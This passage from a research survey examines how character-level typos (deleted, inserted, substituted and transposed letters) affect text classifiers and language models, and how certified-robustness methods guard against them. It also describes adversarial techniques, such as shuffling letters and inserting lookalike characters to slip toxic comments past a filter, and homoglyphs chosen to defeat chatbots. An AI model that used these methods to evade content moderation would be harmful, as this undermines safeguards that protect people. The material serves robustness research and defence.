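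| Task | Average words | Accuracy, undefended | Accuracy, CERT-ED | Median radius (words) | Seconds per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG-News) | 38 | 94.8% | 91.7% | 3 | 2.4 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 231 | 93.5% | 88.3% | 2 | 3.3 |
| Spam (SpamAssassin) | 228 | 98.0% | 97.8% | 6 | 3.3 |
| Unreliable news (LUN) | 270 | 99.2% | 98.3% | 6 | 4.8 |
| Unreliable news (SatNews) | 385 | 94.2% | 93.2% | 5 | 5.8 |

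Film reviews and spam messages are about equally long, but the radius for spam is three times as large. Huang and colleagues point out that the sentiment of a review may depend on a single adjective, whereas signs of fake news tend to run through the whole text. Deleting the one word that matters splits the vote. Text length also limits how much the program can delete. At a deletion rate of 99%, about two thirds of the copies of a 38-word news item are empty, and accuracy on AG-News drops to 25%.

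A radius of 6 is still modest for a spam message of 228 words, which would contain about 11 misspelt words at the 5% error rate that Kukich reports for typed telephone conversations. But the vote can help beyond its guarantee. Huang and colleagues tried DeepWordBug, an attack that looks for the most important words and changes letters in them. It cut accuracy on film reviews from 94.8% to 30.0% for the undefended model and from 87.9% to 49.9% for CERT-ED.

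A larger guaranteed radius can force a model to make mistakes. The RS-Del paper gives the example of "He likes cat" and "He hates cat", which differ by one word. A sentiment model with a guaranteed radius of 1 around either sentence must give both the same label, so it gets one of them wrong. Deleting a single character can also change the meaning, as in *planet* to *plane*, so the label should sometimes change too.

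A fixed deletion rate suits texts of average length but leaves more words than necessary in longer ones. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) therefore raises the rate with length, so that a long text keeps about as many words as an average one. For film reviews, that means keeping 23 words, so the program deletes 90% of a 230-word review and 95% of a 460-word one. This raises the mean radius from 2.35 to 2.86 words. A version that tunes the rate separately for each range of lengths does much better on spam, raising the mean radius from 5.03 to 12.35 words. Accuracy falls by less than a point, to 96.9%, and the time per message drops from 3.3 to 1.9 seconds because the thinned copies are shorter. Both versions do poorly on a hard task with fine distinctions. In predicting which of five ratings a Yelp review gave, RoBERTa scored 69.3% undefended and about 57% with either version,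 for a mean radius of one word or less.

Many other guarantees for text use Hamming distance, which counts the positions at which two sequences of equal length differ. *CluCERT* (2025), a method for large language models, is a recent example. These guarantees cover replaced tokens, but not text with even one token missing or added.

Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, present LipsLev, a method that provides a guarantee without voting. It calculates the most that one character edit can change the gap between the scores of the top two labels. If the gap is 2.5 times that amount, two edits can't close it. The calculation takes one run of the model, and the guarantee holds with certainty rather than with 95% confidence. To keep the effect of each edit small, the method limits every layer of the model during training.

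This lowers accuracy a lot. On AG-News, the best model classified 74.8% of the clean texts correctly. Its answers were guaranteed to stay correct under any one-character edit for 38.8% of the texts, and under any two for 13.9%. Testing every possible one-character edit showed that the model stayed correct on 62.1% of the texts, so LipsLev failed to certify over a third of the texts that were robust to one edit. But the exhaustive check took 29 seconds per text, while LipsLev took about a hundredth of a second. On film reviews, the model with the best clean accuracy, 74.6%, had guarantees for 31.4% of the reviews at one edit and 5.9% at two.

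A radius of 2 words covers every single-character edit, including one that removes or adds a space. CERT-ED's median radius on AG-News is 3 words, so it protects at least half of the texts against any such edit. Its clean accuracy is also much higher than LipsLev's, but it needs 5,000 runs of a larger model per text. LipsLev works only for simple convolutional networks, which slide a small filter along the text, and the models in these experiments had a single convolutional layer. Abad Rocamora and colleagues explain that transformers, the design behind RoBERTa and most current language models, have no fixed limit on how much a small change in the input can alter the output. Tokenisers add to the difficulty because one deleted letter can change several tokens. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a tutorial on such guarantees, still describes LipsLev as a first step towards applying them to language.

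## Insertion: can the model ignore what does not belong?

The common variants of insertion differ in where the new character goes and where it comes from.

| Variant | Where it goes | Where it comes from | *friendly* becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated character | next to the original | the word itself | friendlly |
| Keyboard slip | next to the intended letter | a neighbouring key | friendkly |
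| Random letter | anywhere in the word | the language's alphabet | frienvdly |
| Punctuation | anywhere in the word | punctuation marks | frie;ndly |
| Space | inside the word | the space bar | fri endly |
| Letter group or emoji | either end | common letter groups, or a list of emoji | ingfriendly |
| Rare character | anywhere in the word | all of Unicode | frienᚠdly |

The model only has to find the extra character, but the spelling doesn't always show which one it is. Removing one letter from *coast* can give *cost*, *coat* or *cast*, and *coast* is itself a word. In "The coast of the room was too high", only the context shows that the writer meant *cost*.

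A rune or a semicolon in the middle of a word is easier to spot than an extra letter, because it almost never belongs there. *Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models* (Ayadi, Daróczi and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests punctuation and digits ("Fra!nce") separately from random letters ("rFrance"). It also inserts random emoji, which is safe in its quiz questions but risky in reviews, where emoji express feelings. Adding an angry face to "The service was friendly and quick" while keeping the label "positive" teaches the model to ignore useful evidence.

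### How one extra character moves the rest

Because an insertion shifts every later letter, the number of positions that change depends on where the new character lands:

| Input | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | Positions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| friendly | f | r | i | e | n | d | l | y | | |
| friemdly (substitution) | f | r | i | e | **m** | d | l | y | | 1 |
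| friendlly | f | r | i | e | n | d | l | **l** | **y** | 2 |
| xfriendly | **x** | **f** | **r** | **i** | **e** | **n** | **d** | **l** | **y** | 9 |

This matters most for a model that treats each position as a separate input. RETVec's encoder, for example, turns each character into 24 binary digits and joins them in order, so the digits for an *f* appear in a different part of the list when it is the first character than when it is the second. Bursztein and colleagues found that the encoder struggled with insertions on its own. The full system, which adds a small trained network, struggled less.

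The encoder also reads only the first 16 characters of a word. If *k* extra characters precede a word of *n* letters and *n* + *k* exceeds 16, the encoder does not read the last *n* + *k* − 16 letters.

| Word | Surplus characters in front | What the encoder reads | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| recommendations | 0 | recommendations | nothing |
| recommendations | 3 | +++recommendatio | ns |
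| comfortable | 9 | +++++++++comfort | able |

With three characters in front, *recommendation* and *recommendations* become the same input. With nine, so do *comfortable* and *comfortless*.

Ordinary typos rarely cause this. Over 95% of the words in RETVec's training list have fewer than 16 characters, and the median is about eight, so a typical word loses nothing until the prefix reaches nine characters. Word endings also contribute little to some tasks. A version of RETVec that read only the first eight characters of each word classified 92.8% of Amazon reviews correctly as positive or negative, compared with 92.9% for the standard version. An attacker could still hide a word completely by attaching 16 symbols to the front of it, unless the software separates symbols from letters first.

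### Adding a space and removing one

An inserted space splits a word, as in *fri endly*. Like a deleted space, it can produce real words by accident. For example, "The porter was nowhere to be found" can become "The porter was now here to be found", where every word passes a dictionary check.

A split, where a space is added inside a word, is easier to repair than a join, where the space between two words is deleted. "The service was fri endly and quick" has six spaces, so there are only six ways to remove one. In "The service was friendlyand quick", the missing space could go into any of 24 gaps between letters. However, the clean sentence has 23 places inside words to add a space and only five spaces to delete, so a program that chooses among these edits with equal probability will make far more splits than joins.

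If an encoder reads at most 16 characters per word, joining *recommendations* to *and* makes an 18-character word, and the encoder drops the last two characters. Splitting *recommendations* loses no letters because each half fits within the limit, but the encoder receives two unfamiliar words.

### Slips and deliberate lengthening

People repeat letters by accident, as in *lettter*, and on purpose, as in *soooo*. *Hahahaha, Duuuude, Yeeessss!* (Gray, Danforth and Dodds, 2019) studied deliberate lengthening in about 100 billion tweets. Lengthening can strengthen a word (*huuuuuge*), show excitement (*yeeeessss*) or signal sarcasm (*suuuuure*).

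The number of extra letters helps distinguish a slip from deliberate stretching. In the tweets, plain *goal* is about 100 times as common as any one stretched spelling, but people who stretch it are more likely to add a few letters than one. A single extra letter is therefore more likely to be a slip than a long run is, although holding a key down too long can also produce a run. Real double letters complicate the count. *Too* looks like *to* with one extra letter, so Gray and colleagues treat both as unstretched and start counting at *tooo*.

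In *The Overlooked Repetitive Lengthening Form in Sentiment Analysis*, Wang and Dragut (2026) found repeated letters (*loooove*) or repeated punctuation (*love!!!!*) in 13.4% of tweets, 11.3% of restaurant reviews and 4.3% of electronics reviews.

They then tested whether sentences with lengthening reveal more about the writer's opinion. Models and people judged whether a whole review or tweet was positive from one sentence with lengthening and, for comparison, from a random sentence without it in the same text. People were right for 90.0% of the lengthened sentences and 85.5% of the others, in a sample of 200. RoBERTa scored 85.9% and 84.4%, while GPT-4 did about equally well on both, at 86.3% and 86.2%.

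Wang and Dragut conclude that lengthening expresses sentiment, but their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the extra letters. People probably lengthen words when they are stating an opinion, and "I loooove this phone" would reveal that opinion in normal spelling too. A better test would compare each sentence with a copy that has the repeated letters removed. The advantage was also uneven across the three smaller models and five kinds of text they tested, as sentences with lengthened words did better in only 10 of the 15 combinations.

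Whether a model should ignore lengthening depends on its task. "The room was soooo good" is positive with or without the extra letters, so a model that only separates positive from negative reviews can ignore them. A model that predicts star ratings may need them to tell "good" from "very good". Sarcasm is the hardest case, because "Suuuuure, the service was quick" is probably a complaint, while "Sure, the service was quick" may not be.

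Repeating one letter in a training example and keeping its label mostly imitates typing slips, so it is a reasonable use of noise-augmented training. Adding five letters may change the meaning, in which case the edit is no longer a perturbation in the sense used here. For long runs of a repeated letter, it is safer to use real examples with their own labels.

### What collapsing repeats destroys

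Some developers remove repeated characters before the model receives the text. The 2025 survey *The Text Classification Pipeline* describes a step that reduces every repeated character to a single one. Without this step, a classifier may treat a lengthened word as a separate word and give it too little weight because it is rare.

In the survey's own examples, the rule correctly turns *greeeeeat* into *great*, but it turns *cooooool* into *col* and *goooood* into *god*. It also damages words that nobody lengthened, changing "The dinner was too good" to "The diner was to god".

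If the developer applies the same rule to the training text, *leter* does little harm, because the model learns that it means *letter*. But *dinner* and *diner* still become the same string, and the model can tell them apart only by context. The rule does more harm if the developer adds it after training the model on normal text. Every word with a double letter then reaches the model misspelt, so the normaliser, which is meant to clean up the text, introduces deletion errors.

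A gentler rule shortens runs of three or more identical letters to two. It leaves nearly all correct English words alone and repairs both *goooood* and *lettter*, but it turns *greeeeeat* into *greeat* and doesn't fix *friendlly*. A dictionary can help by showing which shorter spellings are words, but it isn't enough to distinguish *god* in "Oh my gooood" from *good* in "The food was gooood".

*Adapting Sequence to Sequence models for Text Normalization in Social Media* (Lourentzou, Manghnani and Zhai, 2019) presents a normaliser that uses the whole sentence to choose corrections. The paper classes *cooooool* as emphasis, but the target output is plain *cool*, so even a perfect correction loses the emphasis. A developer could keep the emphasis by adding a marker after the corrected word. The survey describes a similar treatment for emoticons, which developers can replace with words such as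 *sad*.

### How much harm insertions do

*LANTERN* (Kodavali and Singh, 2026) measured the effect of repeated letters separately from that of deletions and typing errors. It used MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, and changed words in the questions but not in the answer options. The 12 open models tested, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, averaged 59.4% on clean questions. The table shows their average loss in percentage points.

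| Share of words changed | One letter doubled | One letter removed | Typing errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 30% | 1.7 | 3.2 | 3.9 |
| 50% | 2.7 | 5.4 | 6.1 |

With half the words changed, doubling a letter was the mildest of the three edits for every model.

On MMLU-Pro, a harder test with up to ten answer options, two small Gemma models improved from 7% to 22% and from 9% to 29% when 10% of the words had doubled letters. Both clean scores are below the 10% expected from guessing among ten options, so something probably went wrong in the clean test, though Kodavali and Singh describe these models as especially robust. The other ten models lost 1.7 points on average when half the words had a doubled letter, and 3.2 points when half were missing a letter.

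In Moradi and Samwald's tests of older models, inserting a repeated letter lowered the average score by about ten points, as did inserting a random one. Kodavali and Singh did not test random insertions, so their results don't show whether this has changed.

In *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) added one, two or three invisible Unicode characters after every visible one, far more than any typist would insert. They wanted to stop students from pasting exam questions into a chatbot. The student sees a normal question, but the copied text contains the extra characters. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

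| Model | Clean | 1 extra | 2 extra | 3 extra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 94.4% | 88.5% | 80.0% | 70.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, with reasoning | 96.4% | 79.8% | 52.2% | 36.6% |
| Qwen3-30B, with reasoning | 95.6% | 57.5% | 7.0% | 2.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.6% | 10.0% | 1.1% | 1.1% |

Models with nearly the same accuracy on clean text differ widely when extra characters are inserted, so clean accuracy is a poor predictor of how well a model ignores them. Predictable noise is easier to ignore. Qwen3-30B's accuracy rose from 2.2% to 67.1% when Zhuo and colleagues always inserted the same invisible character instead of drawing from 256 different ones.

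Visible characters were more harmful. Asterisks alone did about as much harm as the full set of invisible characters. Inserting a single letter *A* after each character cut accuracy to 3.2%, lower than with two *A*s. The tokeniser had often merged the single *A* with a neighbouring letter into one token. When the researchers made the tokeniser treat every character as a separate token, one *A* no longer did more harm than two.

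Most of the loss came from the inserted characters rather than from splitting words into characters. Given clean problems one character at a time, Qwen3-30B still solved 91.4%, compared with 94.1% under normal tokenisation.

The model did better when it removed these characters explicitly. With its reasoning mode off and one invisible character inserted after each visible one, Qwen3-30B solved 43.4% of the problems. Telling it to remove the meaningless characters first raised this to 66.0%, and a worked example of this step raised it to 78.8%.

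## Substitution: can the model discount a wrong character?

A substitution replaces a correct letter with a wrong one. In *friemdly*, the *m* is evidence for some other word, so the model has to give it less weight than the seven correct letters.

How hard this is depends on where the new character comes from.

| Source of the new character | *friendly* becomes | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Any character | frie¿dly | rejecting a symbol that can't belong |
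| Any letter of the alphabet | friexdly | restoring a letter without a clue |
| Neighbouring key | friemdly | slips of the finger |
| Other case | frieNdly | handling of capitals |
| Lookalike | friеndly (with a Cyrillic *е*) | handling of Unicode |
| Digit used as a letter | fri3ndly | deliberate respelling |
| Similar shape | fricndly | scanned text |

Some wrong letters can help the model infer the right one. On a QWERTY keyboard, an *m* typed by mistake probably stands for *n*, *j* or *k*, the letters around it. If the wrong letter was drawn at random, the right one could be any of the other 25.

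### How a program imitates a keyboard slip

A program that makes keyboard typos needs a layout map, which lists the neighbours of each key. It then works as follows:

1. Choose a word.
2. Choose a letter in that word.
3. Look up the letter's neighbours in the map.
4. Draw one of them at random.
5. Give it the case of the old letter and put it in the same place.

In "The cat was outside", the program might choose *cat* and then the *t*, whose neighbours are *r*, *y*, *f* and *g*. If it draws the *r*, the result is "The car was outside". With equal chances at every step, this happens on average once in 4 × 3 × 4 = 48 runs. If the program instead chose the *T* in *The* and drew a *y*, step 5 would produce *Yhe* rather than *yhe*.

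To avoid real words like *car*, the program can check each result against a dictionary and try another substitution if it finds a match, but then the test leaves out a mistake that people make. Numbers are a bigger problem because changing a digit always gives another valid number. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore leaves numbers unchanged, including number words such as *three*.

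Their program, MulTypo, also chooses long words more often, because people make more typos in them. A word's chance of being chosen is proportional to the square root of its length. In the example, *outside* would have a 34% chance and *cat* 22%, instead of 25% each. Within a word, MulTypo favours letters towards the end.

*SenTest* (Chavan, Patankar and colleagues, 2023) changes letters in 5% of the words, but its program first removes punctuation and lowercases the text. Unless the clean text is prepared the same way, part of any drop in accuracy comes from the missing capitals and punctuation.

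The layout map matters too. The table shows what a slip can do to *cat* on three keyboards, counting only letter keys.

| Layout | *c* becomes | *a* becomes | *t* becomes | Chance of a common word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QWERTY | x, v, d, f | q, w, s, z | r, y, f, g | 25% |
| AZERTY (French) | x, v, d, f | q, z | r, y, f, g | 25% |
| Dvorak | g, r, h, t | o | h, n, c, r, m, w | 61% |

Replacing one letter of *cat* with a neighbouring key can produce the common words *vat*, *fat* and *car* on QWERTY and AZERTY. On Dvorak, a layout that puts the most frequent letters on the middle row, it can produce *rat*, *hat*, *cot*, *can* and *car*. *Friemdly* is a neighbouring-key slip on QWERTY, where *m* is next to *n*, but not on AZERTY, where *m* is next to *l* and far from *n*.

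Two maps of the same keyboard can also differ. *Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2020) changes *study* to *st8dy* in one example, so its map evidently includes the row of digits above the letters.

A program that replaces whole written characters doesn't reproduce the errors people make when typing Korean. Each key types one part of a syllable, and the computer assembles the parts into a block. *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a slip either produces a different valid syllable or leaves a stray part outside any block. For example, hitting ㄴ instead of the neighboring ㅇ at the end of 강 (river) gives 간 (liver).

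### How much harm a wrong letter does

*Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?* (Hu, Segura and colleagues, 2026) compared replacing a character with one from a neighbouring key and replacing it with a random letter, keeping everything else the same. The study tested five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on six sets of questions in maths, programming, science and general knowledge. The table gives the loss in accuracy as a share of accuracy on clean text.

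| Edit | Example | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Random letter instead of the right one | friexdly | 5.9% |
| Neighbouring key instead of the right one | friemdly | 5.0% |
| Neighbour swap | freindly | 2.8% |
| Neighbouring key as well as the right one | friemndly | 2.1% |
| Doubled letter | friendlly | 1.4% |

Substituting neighbouring keys did slightly less harm than substituting random letters, on average and on five of the six sets. The clue in a keyboard slip may help a little, but Hu and colleagues suggest another reason, which is that QWERTY separates letters that often occur together, so a slip less often produces a plausible piece of text. If they are right, the advantage should shrink or disappear on a layout like Dvorak. Zhao and colleagues, whose typos come from all four families, also found models more robust to typos that respect the keyboard, and they suspect that similar typos appeared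 in the models' training text.

Both *friemdly* and *friemndly* contain the wrong letter *m*, but the loss is less than half as large for *friemndly*, which keeps the correct *n*. Most of the harm therefore seems to come from losing the right letter rather than from the presence of a wrong one. The set of edits did not include *friedly*, which would have tested this directly because only the *n* is missing.

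The gap widens with more errors. In a further test on two of the models, with errors in 15.7% of characters, replacing letters lowered performance by 23.8 percentage points, while swapping or doubling them lowered it by 2.4. Moradi and Samwald had found hardly any difference between the operations for BERT, so a ranking of the operations for one generation of models may not hold for another.

Studies disagree on whether reasoning before answering reduces the harm from wrong characters. Hu and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on 164 maths problems with its reasoning mode off and on. With reasoning on, the loss from neighbouring-key substitutions fell from 6.8 points to 1.8, and the loss from random-letter substitutions disappeared. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a larger average loss from keyboard noise with built-in reasoning (14.7 points) than without it (9.3). It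 attributes this to long chains of reasoning carrying an early misreading forward. The tests are small (GPT-4o was tested on 100 questions per task) and cover different models and tasks, so the question is still open.

Larger models lose accuracy too. GPT-4o's fell from 90% to 82% on yes/no questions and from 92% to 78% on questions about everyday physics. *Brittlebench* (2026) found that typos and spacing errors together lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy about as much as they lowered that of open models, but it does not separate substitutions from the other errors.

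### Capitals and scanned text

Converting all input to lower case, as Abad Rocamora and colleagues do, makes a model completely immune to case changes, but it also turns *Polish* and *polish* into the same word. Capitals also seem to help models a little. When Hu and colleagues converted questions to lower case and removed the punctuation, accuracy fell by 2.7%, although they did not measure the two changes separately.

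Software that scans a printed page may confuse characters with similar shapes, reading an *e* as a *c* or an *l* as a 1. A program can imitate these errors in the same way as keyboard typos, using a table of similar shapes instead of the layout map. A model trained only on keyboard typos gets little practice with scanning errors, because *e* and *c* are not neighbours on the keyboard.

The imitation is incomplete in two ways. Scanners also misread groups of letters, as when *rn* becomes *m* and *modern* turns into *modem*, which takes a substitution and a deletion. A scanner that misreads a letter in one typeface also tends to misread it throughout the document. A bad scan may therefore leave no correct copies of a word for the model to rely on, while a program that draws each error independently usually leaves some.

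### Lookalikes and digits

Lookalike characters vary in how closely they resemble the originals. *Data interference* (2025), which deals with homoglyphs in text collections, quotes a definition that covers both indistinguishable and highly similar characters. Readers can't tell a Cyrillic *а* from a Latin *a*. They notice the accent in *â* but still read the letter easily, and they need a moment to recognize a Greek *Λ* as an *A*.

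Leetspeak, which replaces letters with digits, comes from online slang and also helps people get insults past filters. The substitutions vary, and some make text hard to read. *Interpreting the Robustness of Neural NLP Models to Textual Perturbations* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which 3 replaces both *e* and *w*, and 4 replaces both *h* and *y*, so that "would be today" becomes "30uld 63 t0da4".

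Only some letters have a lookalike or a matching digit, which limits the share of characters that can be replaced. *Pixel-KWS* (2026), which presents a system for finding typed phrases in recorded speech, uses ten lookalikes and eight digits. Replacing every eligible letter changes only 67% of all characters when the program uses lookalikes and 42% when it uses digits. A setting of 50% therefore changes about 34% of all characters with lookalikes and 21% with digits.

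Models from around 2019 did badly on this kind of text. Eger, Şahin and colleagues (2019), in *Text Processing Like Humans Do*, built a program called VIPER, which replaces each character with a fixed probability. It draws the replacement from one of three sets:

- an easy set, with one accented version of each letter, such as *ĉ* for *c*;
- a set based on Unicode names, with up to 20 characters whose official names mention the same letter in the same case;
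- a set based on images, with the 20 characters whose pictures, 24 by 24 pixels, are most similar.

Six people with native or near-native English tried to restore the original sentences. Even with 80% of the characters replaced, they got at least 93% of the characters right on average in every set. They restored 75% of the sentences in the easy set perfectly, compared with 72.5% for clean text, which they sometimes miscopied.

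Perturbing text with the name-based set lowered the models' scores on other tasks. Part-of-speech taggers scored less than 60% of their clean result when VIPER replaced 40% of the characters. A system that converts spelling into pronunciation lost 40% of its clean score when VIPER replaced only 10%. Toxic comment detection was the most robust, losing 30% when VIPER replaced 90%, but guessing earns half the maximum score on its metric, so the loss is larger than it looks.

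Eger and colleagues asked people to restore the text, because labelling word classes would have required trained annotators. People and models therefore did different tasks, and their scores are not comparable. However, people found the easy set much easier than the name-based one, while the models did equally badly on both. For a model that had not seen *ĉ* in training, the character was no closer to *c* than any other unknown symbol.

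Replacing each unusual character with the ordinary one that looks most like it repaired the easy set almost perfectly. However, the same rule would strip the accents from correct Portuguese.

RoBERTa did no better a year later. Eger and Benz replaced characters with lookalikes in a task where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. At the lowest setting, which changes about 4% of the characters, RoBERTa scored over 40% lower than it did on clean text, and at the highest it did worse than guessing. Keyboard typos had a moderate effect.

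Zhang and colleagues offer an explanation for such differences. They measured how easily four models, including BERT and RoBERTa, learned to tell perturbed text from clean text. They also measured how much accuracy models trained on clean text lost on perturbed text. Perturbations that were easier to detect also reduced accuracy more. On film reviews, digits were the easiest substitutions to detect, followed by lookalike characters, random capitals and keyboard slips.

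The amount of noise could also explain that order. In Zhang and colleagues' example sentence, the digits replace 16 characters, the lookalikes 12, the capitals 7 and the keyboard slip 1. If the experiments used similar proportions, the noise that replaced the most characters was also the easiest to notice and the most harmful.

Large language models recognise many lookalike characters. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) describes a search for ones they don't recognise, meant to make exam questions harder to solve with a chatbot. The search asks models about each candidate and keeps those that people can read but the models can't. It found a version of the digit 7 that most of the popular models couldn't read. Because these edits are adversarial, they show that models fail on some lookalikes, but not how often they would fail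 on one chosen at random.

### How to prove that no substitution changes the answer

Testing a model on random typos can miss the ones that make it fail. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (Huang, Stanforth and colleagues, 2019; not the RS-Del group) seeks a guarantee against up to three keyboard typos in the sentence "you've seen them a million times". The sentence has 26 letters, and each can be replaced by one neighbouring key. That gives 26 misspellings with one typo, 325 with two and 2,600 with three, or 2,951 in total. With four neighbours for each letter, there would be 171,704.

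Interval bounds make it unnecessary to test every possible typo. The program tracks the lowest and highest values that each number inside the network could take under any allowed typo. Suppose *A* lies between 1 and 2, *B* lies between 0 and 3, and the next layer computes 2*A* − *B*. The result is at least 2 × 1 − 3 = −1 and at most 2 × 2 − 0 = 4. The program repeats this layer by layer. If the lowest possible score of the correct label is still above the highest possible score of every other label, no allowed typo can change the answer.

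The bounds are conservative. *A* = 1 and *B* = 3 may come from two different misspellings, in which case −1 never occurs. So a failed proof doesn't mean that a harmful typo exists.

To cover several typos at once, the method relies on the fact that substitutions at different positions simply add up. Let *x* be the list of numbers that represents the clean text, and let *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> be the lists after one typo each. The text with both typos is then

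*x* + (*p*<sub>1</sub> − *x*) + (*p*<sub>2</sub> − *x*).

This is the midpoint between *x* + 2(*p*<sub>1</sub> − *x*) and *x* + 2(*p*<sub>2</sub> − *x*), which are the two single typos with their effects doubled. For up to three typos, the program triples the effect of each single typo and computes bounds that cover everything in between. It passes the 26 stretched versions and the clean text through the first layer, then tracks only the two ends of each interval.

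For ordinary models, the intervals become too wide to prove much, so Huang and colleagues also used the bounds in training, penalising the model whenever the worst case favoured a wrong label. To check the results, they tried every allowed combination of typos in each text and counted the text as correct only if the model classified every version correctly.

| Training | Film reviews, clean | Film reviews, up to 3 typos | News topics, clean | News topics, up to 2 typos |
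|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.8% | 10.3% | 89.5% | 65.1% |
| With random typos | 79.8% | 13.7% | 88.4% | 72.0% |
| With typos chosen by an attack | 79.0% | 25.8% | 90.5% | 81.6% |
| With interval bounds | 74.2% | 73.1% | 87.6% | 87.1% |

HotFlip, the attack in the third row, uses the model's gradients to choose substitutions. The model trained on HotFlip's typos classified 74.9% of the film reviews correctly under that attack, but only 25.8% remained correct under the full check. One typo that HotFlip missed changed "choose your reaction" to "choose tour reaction" and reversed the predicted sentiment.

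Training with bounds lowered clean accuracy on film reviews by 5.6 points. The guarantee covers only one neighbour per key, and the networks had just a few layers. Huang and colleagues expect the bounds to loosen as networks get deeper.

### Why the proof does not carry over to insertion and deletion

Interval bounds assign a range to each position in a text of fixed length. *Friendly* has eight positions and *friendlly* has nine, so one set of ranges doesn't fit both. A developer could pad the shorter text with a blank, but an insertion shifts the characters after it, so the ranges would have to cover a change at every position and would be much wider than for a substitution.

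Several edits make the problem worse, because the effects of insertions don't add up as those of substitutions do. Inserting two letters at the front of *friendly* moves the *y* two places. A single insertion moves it one place, and adding the effects of two single insertions doesn't produce the text with both letters inserted, so the stretched versions no longer cover that text.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues tried a workaround for single edits. They ran every misspelled variant of a text through the network up to the layer that sums over all positions, and computed the bounds from there, because the text's length no longer matters after that layer. With insertions, deletions and all substitutions allowed, a film-review sentence could have up to 33,742 variants, compared with 206 in the experiments on keyboard typos. On news topics, the method took 31.5 seconds per text, slightly longer than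 running the whole model on every variant. It proved only 29.1% of the texts robust, less than half of the texts that were in fact robust.

Swapping neighbouring letters doesn't change the length of the text, so Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni could extend the bounds to swaps, provided that no two edits touch the same letter. But the bounds were often too loose to be useful. In a test on film reviews with up to one swap and one keyboard slip, training with bounds for both edits reduced clean accuracy from 77.0% to 58.8%. When they kept the bounds for the slip but searched for the most harmful swap, clean accuracy was 70.2%, and the share of reviews classified correctly under every combination rose slightly, from 47.0% to 48.7%. They also used search for insertions and deletions. Searching finds difficult training examples but doesn't prove that the model is robust, so they had to measure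 the final robustness by trying every variant.

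## Transposition: can the model cope when letters change order?

A transposition keeps every letter of a word and changes only the order. It therefore tests whether a model recognises a word by the letters it contains or by their exact sequence. The variants range from mild to severe:

| Variant | What moves | *friendly* becomes | Possible results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour swap | two adjacent letters | freindly | 7 |
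| Block shuffle | three consecutive letters | frniedly | 25 |
| Inner scramble | all letters but the first and last | fnldeiry | 719 |
| Full scramble | all letters | nlifyedr | 40,319 |

(The counts leave out the original order. The 25 block shuffles include the 7 neighbour swaps.)

### The six orders of a three-letter block

A block of three different letters has six orders. The table works through them for the *ien* in *friendly*.

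| Order | Kind | Result | Edit distance without transposition | Edit distance with transposition | Neighbour swaps needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ien | unchanged | friendly | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ein | neighbour swap | freindly | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| ine | neighbour swap | frinedly | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| eni | rotation | frenidly | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| nie | rotation | frniedly | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| nei | reversal | frneidly | 2 | 2 | 3 |

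If edit distance doesn't include transposition, it is the same for all five ways of reordering a word with three different letters, so it doesn't separate mild shuffles from severe ones. Counting swaps of neighbouring letters does separate them, because each swap reverses the order of one pair and reversing the whole word requires reversing all three pairs.

A program that picks one of the six orders of a three-letter block at random leaves the block unchanged one time in six. If it is set to shuffle a block in 30% of the words, only 25% of the words change. Double letters lower the rate further. The block *ett* in *letter* has only three distinct orders, so it stays the same one time in three. The program can avoid this by redrawing until the block changes.

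To get insults past a filter, Kurita, Belova and Anastasopoulos (2020), in *Towards Robust Toxic Content Classification*, keep a word's first and last letters in place, split the rest into groups of three, and shuffle each group separately. In *friendly*, the groups are *rie* and *ndl*, which gives 6 × 6 = 36 orders instead of the 720 possible if all six inner letters were shuffled together. No letter moves more than two places, so the word stays fairly readable. But this method can't produce *frinedly*, because the *e* and the *n* are in different groups.

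Kurita and colleagues' attack changed only words that are typical of toxic comments. For each word, it chose at random between shuffling its letters, inserting lookalike characters and substituting a similar word from a dictionary. It also repeated harmless phrases at the end of the comment. The attack reduced the share of toxic Wikipedia comments that a BERT-based classifier caught from 91% to 60%, and the share of offensive tweets from 72% to 34%. Shuffling was not tested on its own, so we don't know how much of the drop it caused. Ten people rated 200 of the comments and found the altered versions about as toxic as the originals, but each version got only two ratings, so the test could have missed a small difference.

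### How far a letter can travel

Programs that make neighbour swaps can produce larger changes by accident. With the left-to-right swapping that Heigold and colleagues use, three swaps in a row at the start of *friendly* move the *f* three places:

*friendly* → *rfiendly* → *rifendly* → *riefndly*

With a swap probability of 10% at each position, some letter moves at least two places in about 5% of eight-letter words, or a tenth of those that change at all. With a probability of 50%, this happens in 73% of eight-letter words. The program can prevent it by skipping the next position after every swap, so that no letter moves twice.

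Numbers also need to be protected from swaps. In an example from Heigold and colleagues, swaps turn "on the menu" into "no the mneu" and $10.74 into $1.074. Although a reader can correct the words, they have no way to recover the price.

The severity of an inner scramble depends on the length of the word, because the number of inner orders, (*n* − 2)!, grows quickly:

| Letters | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
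|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
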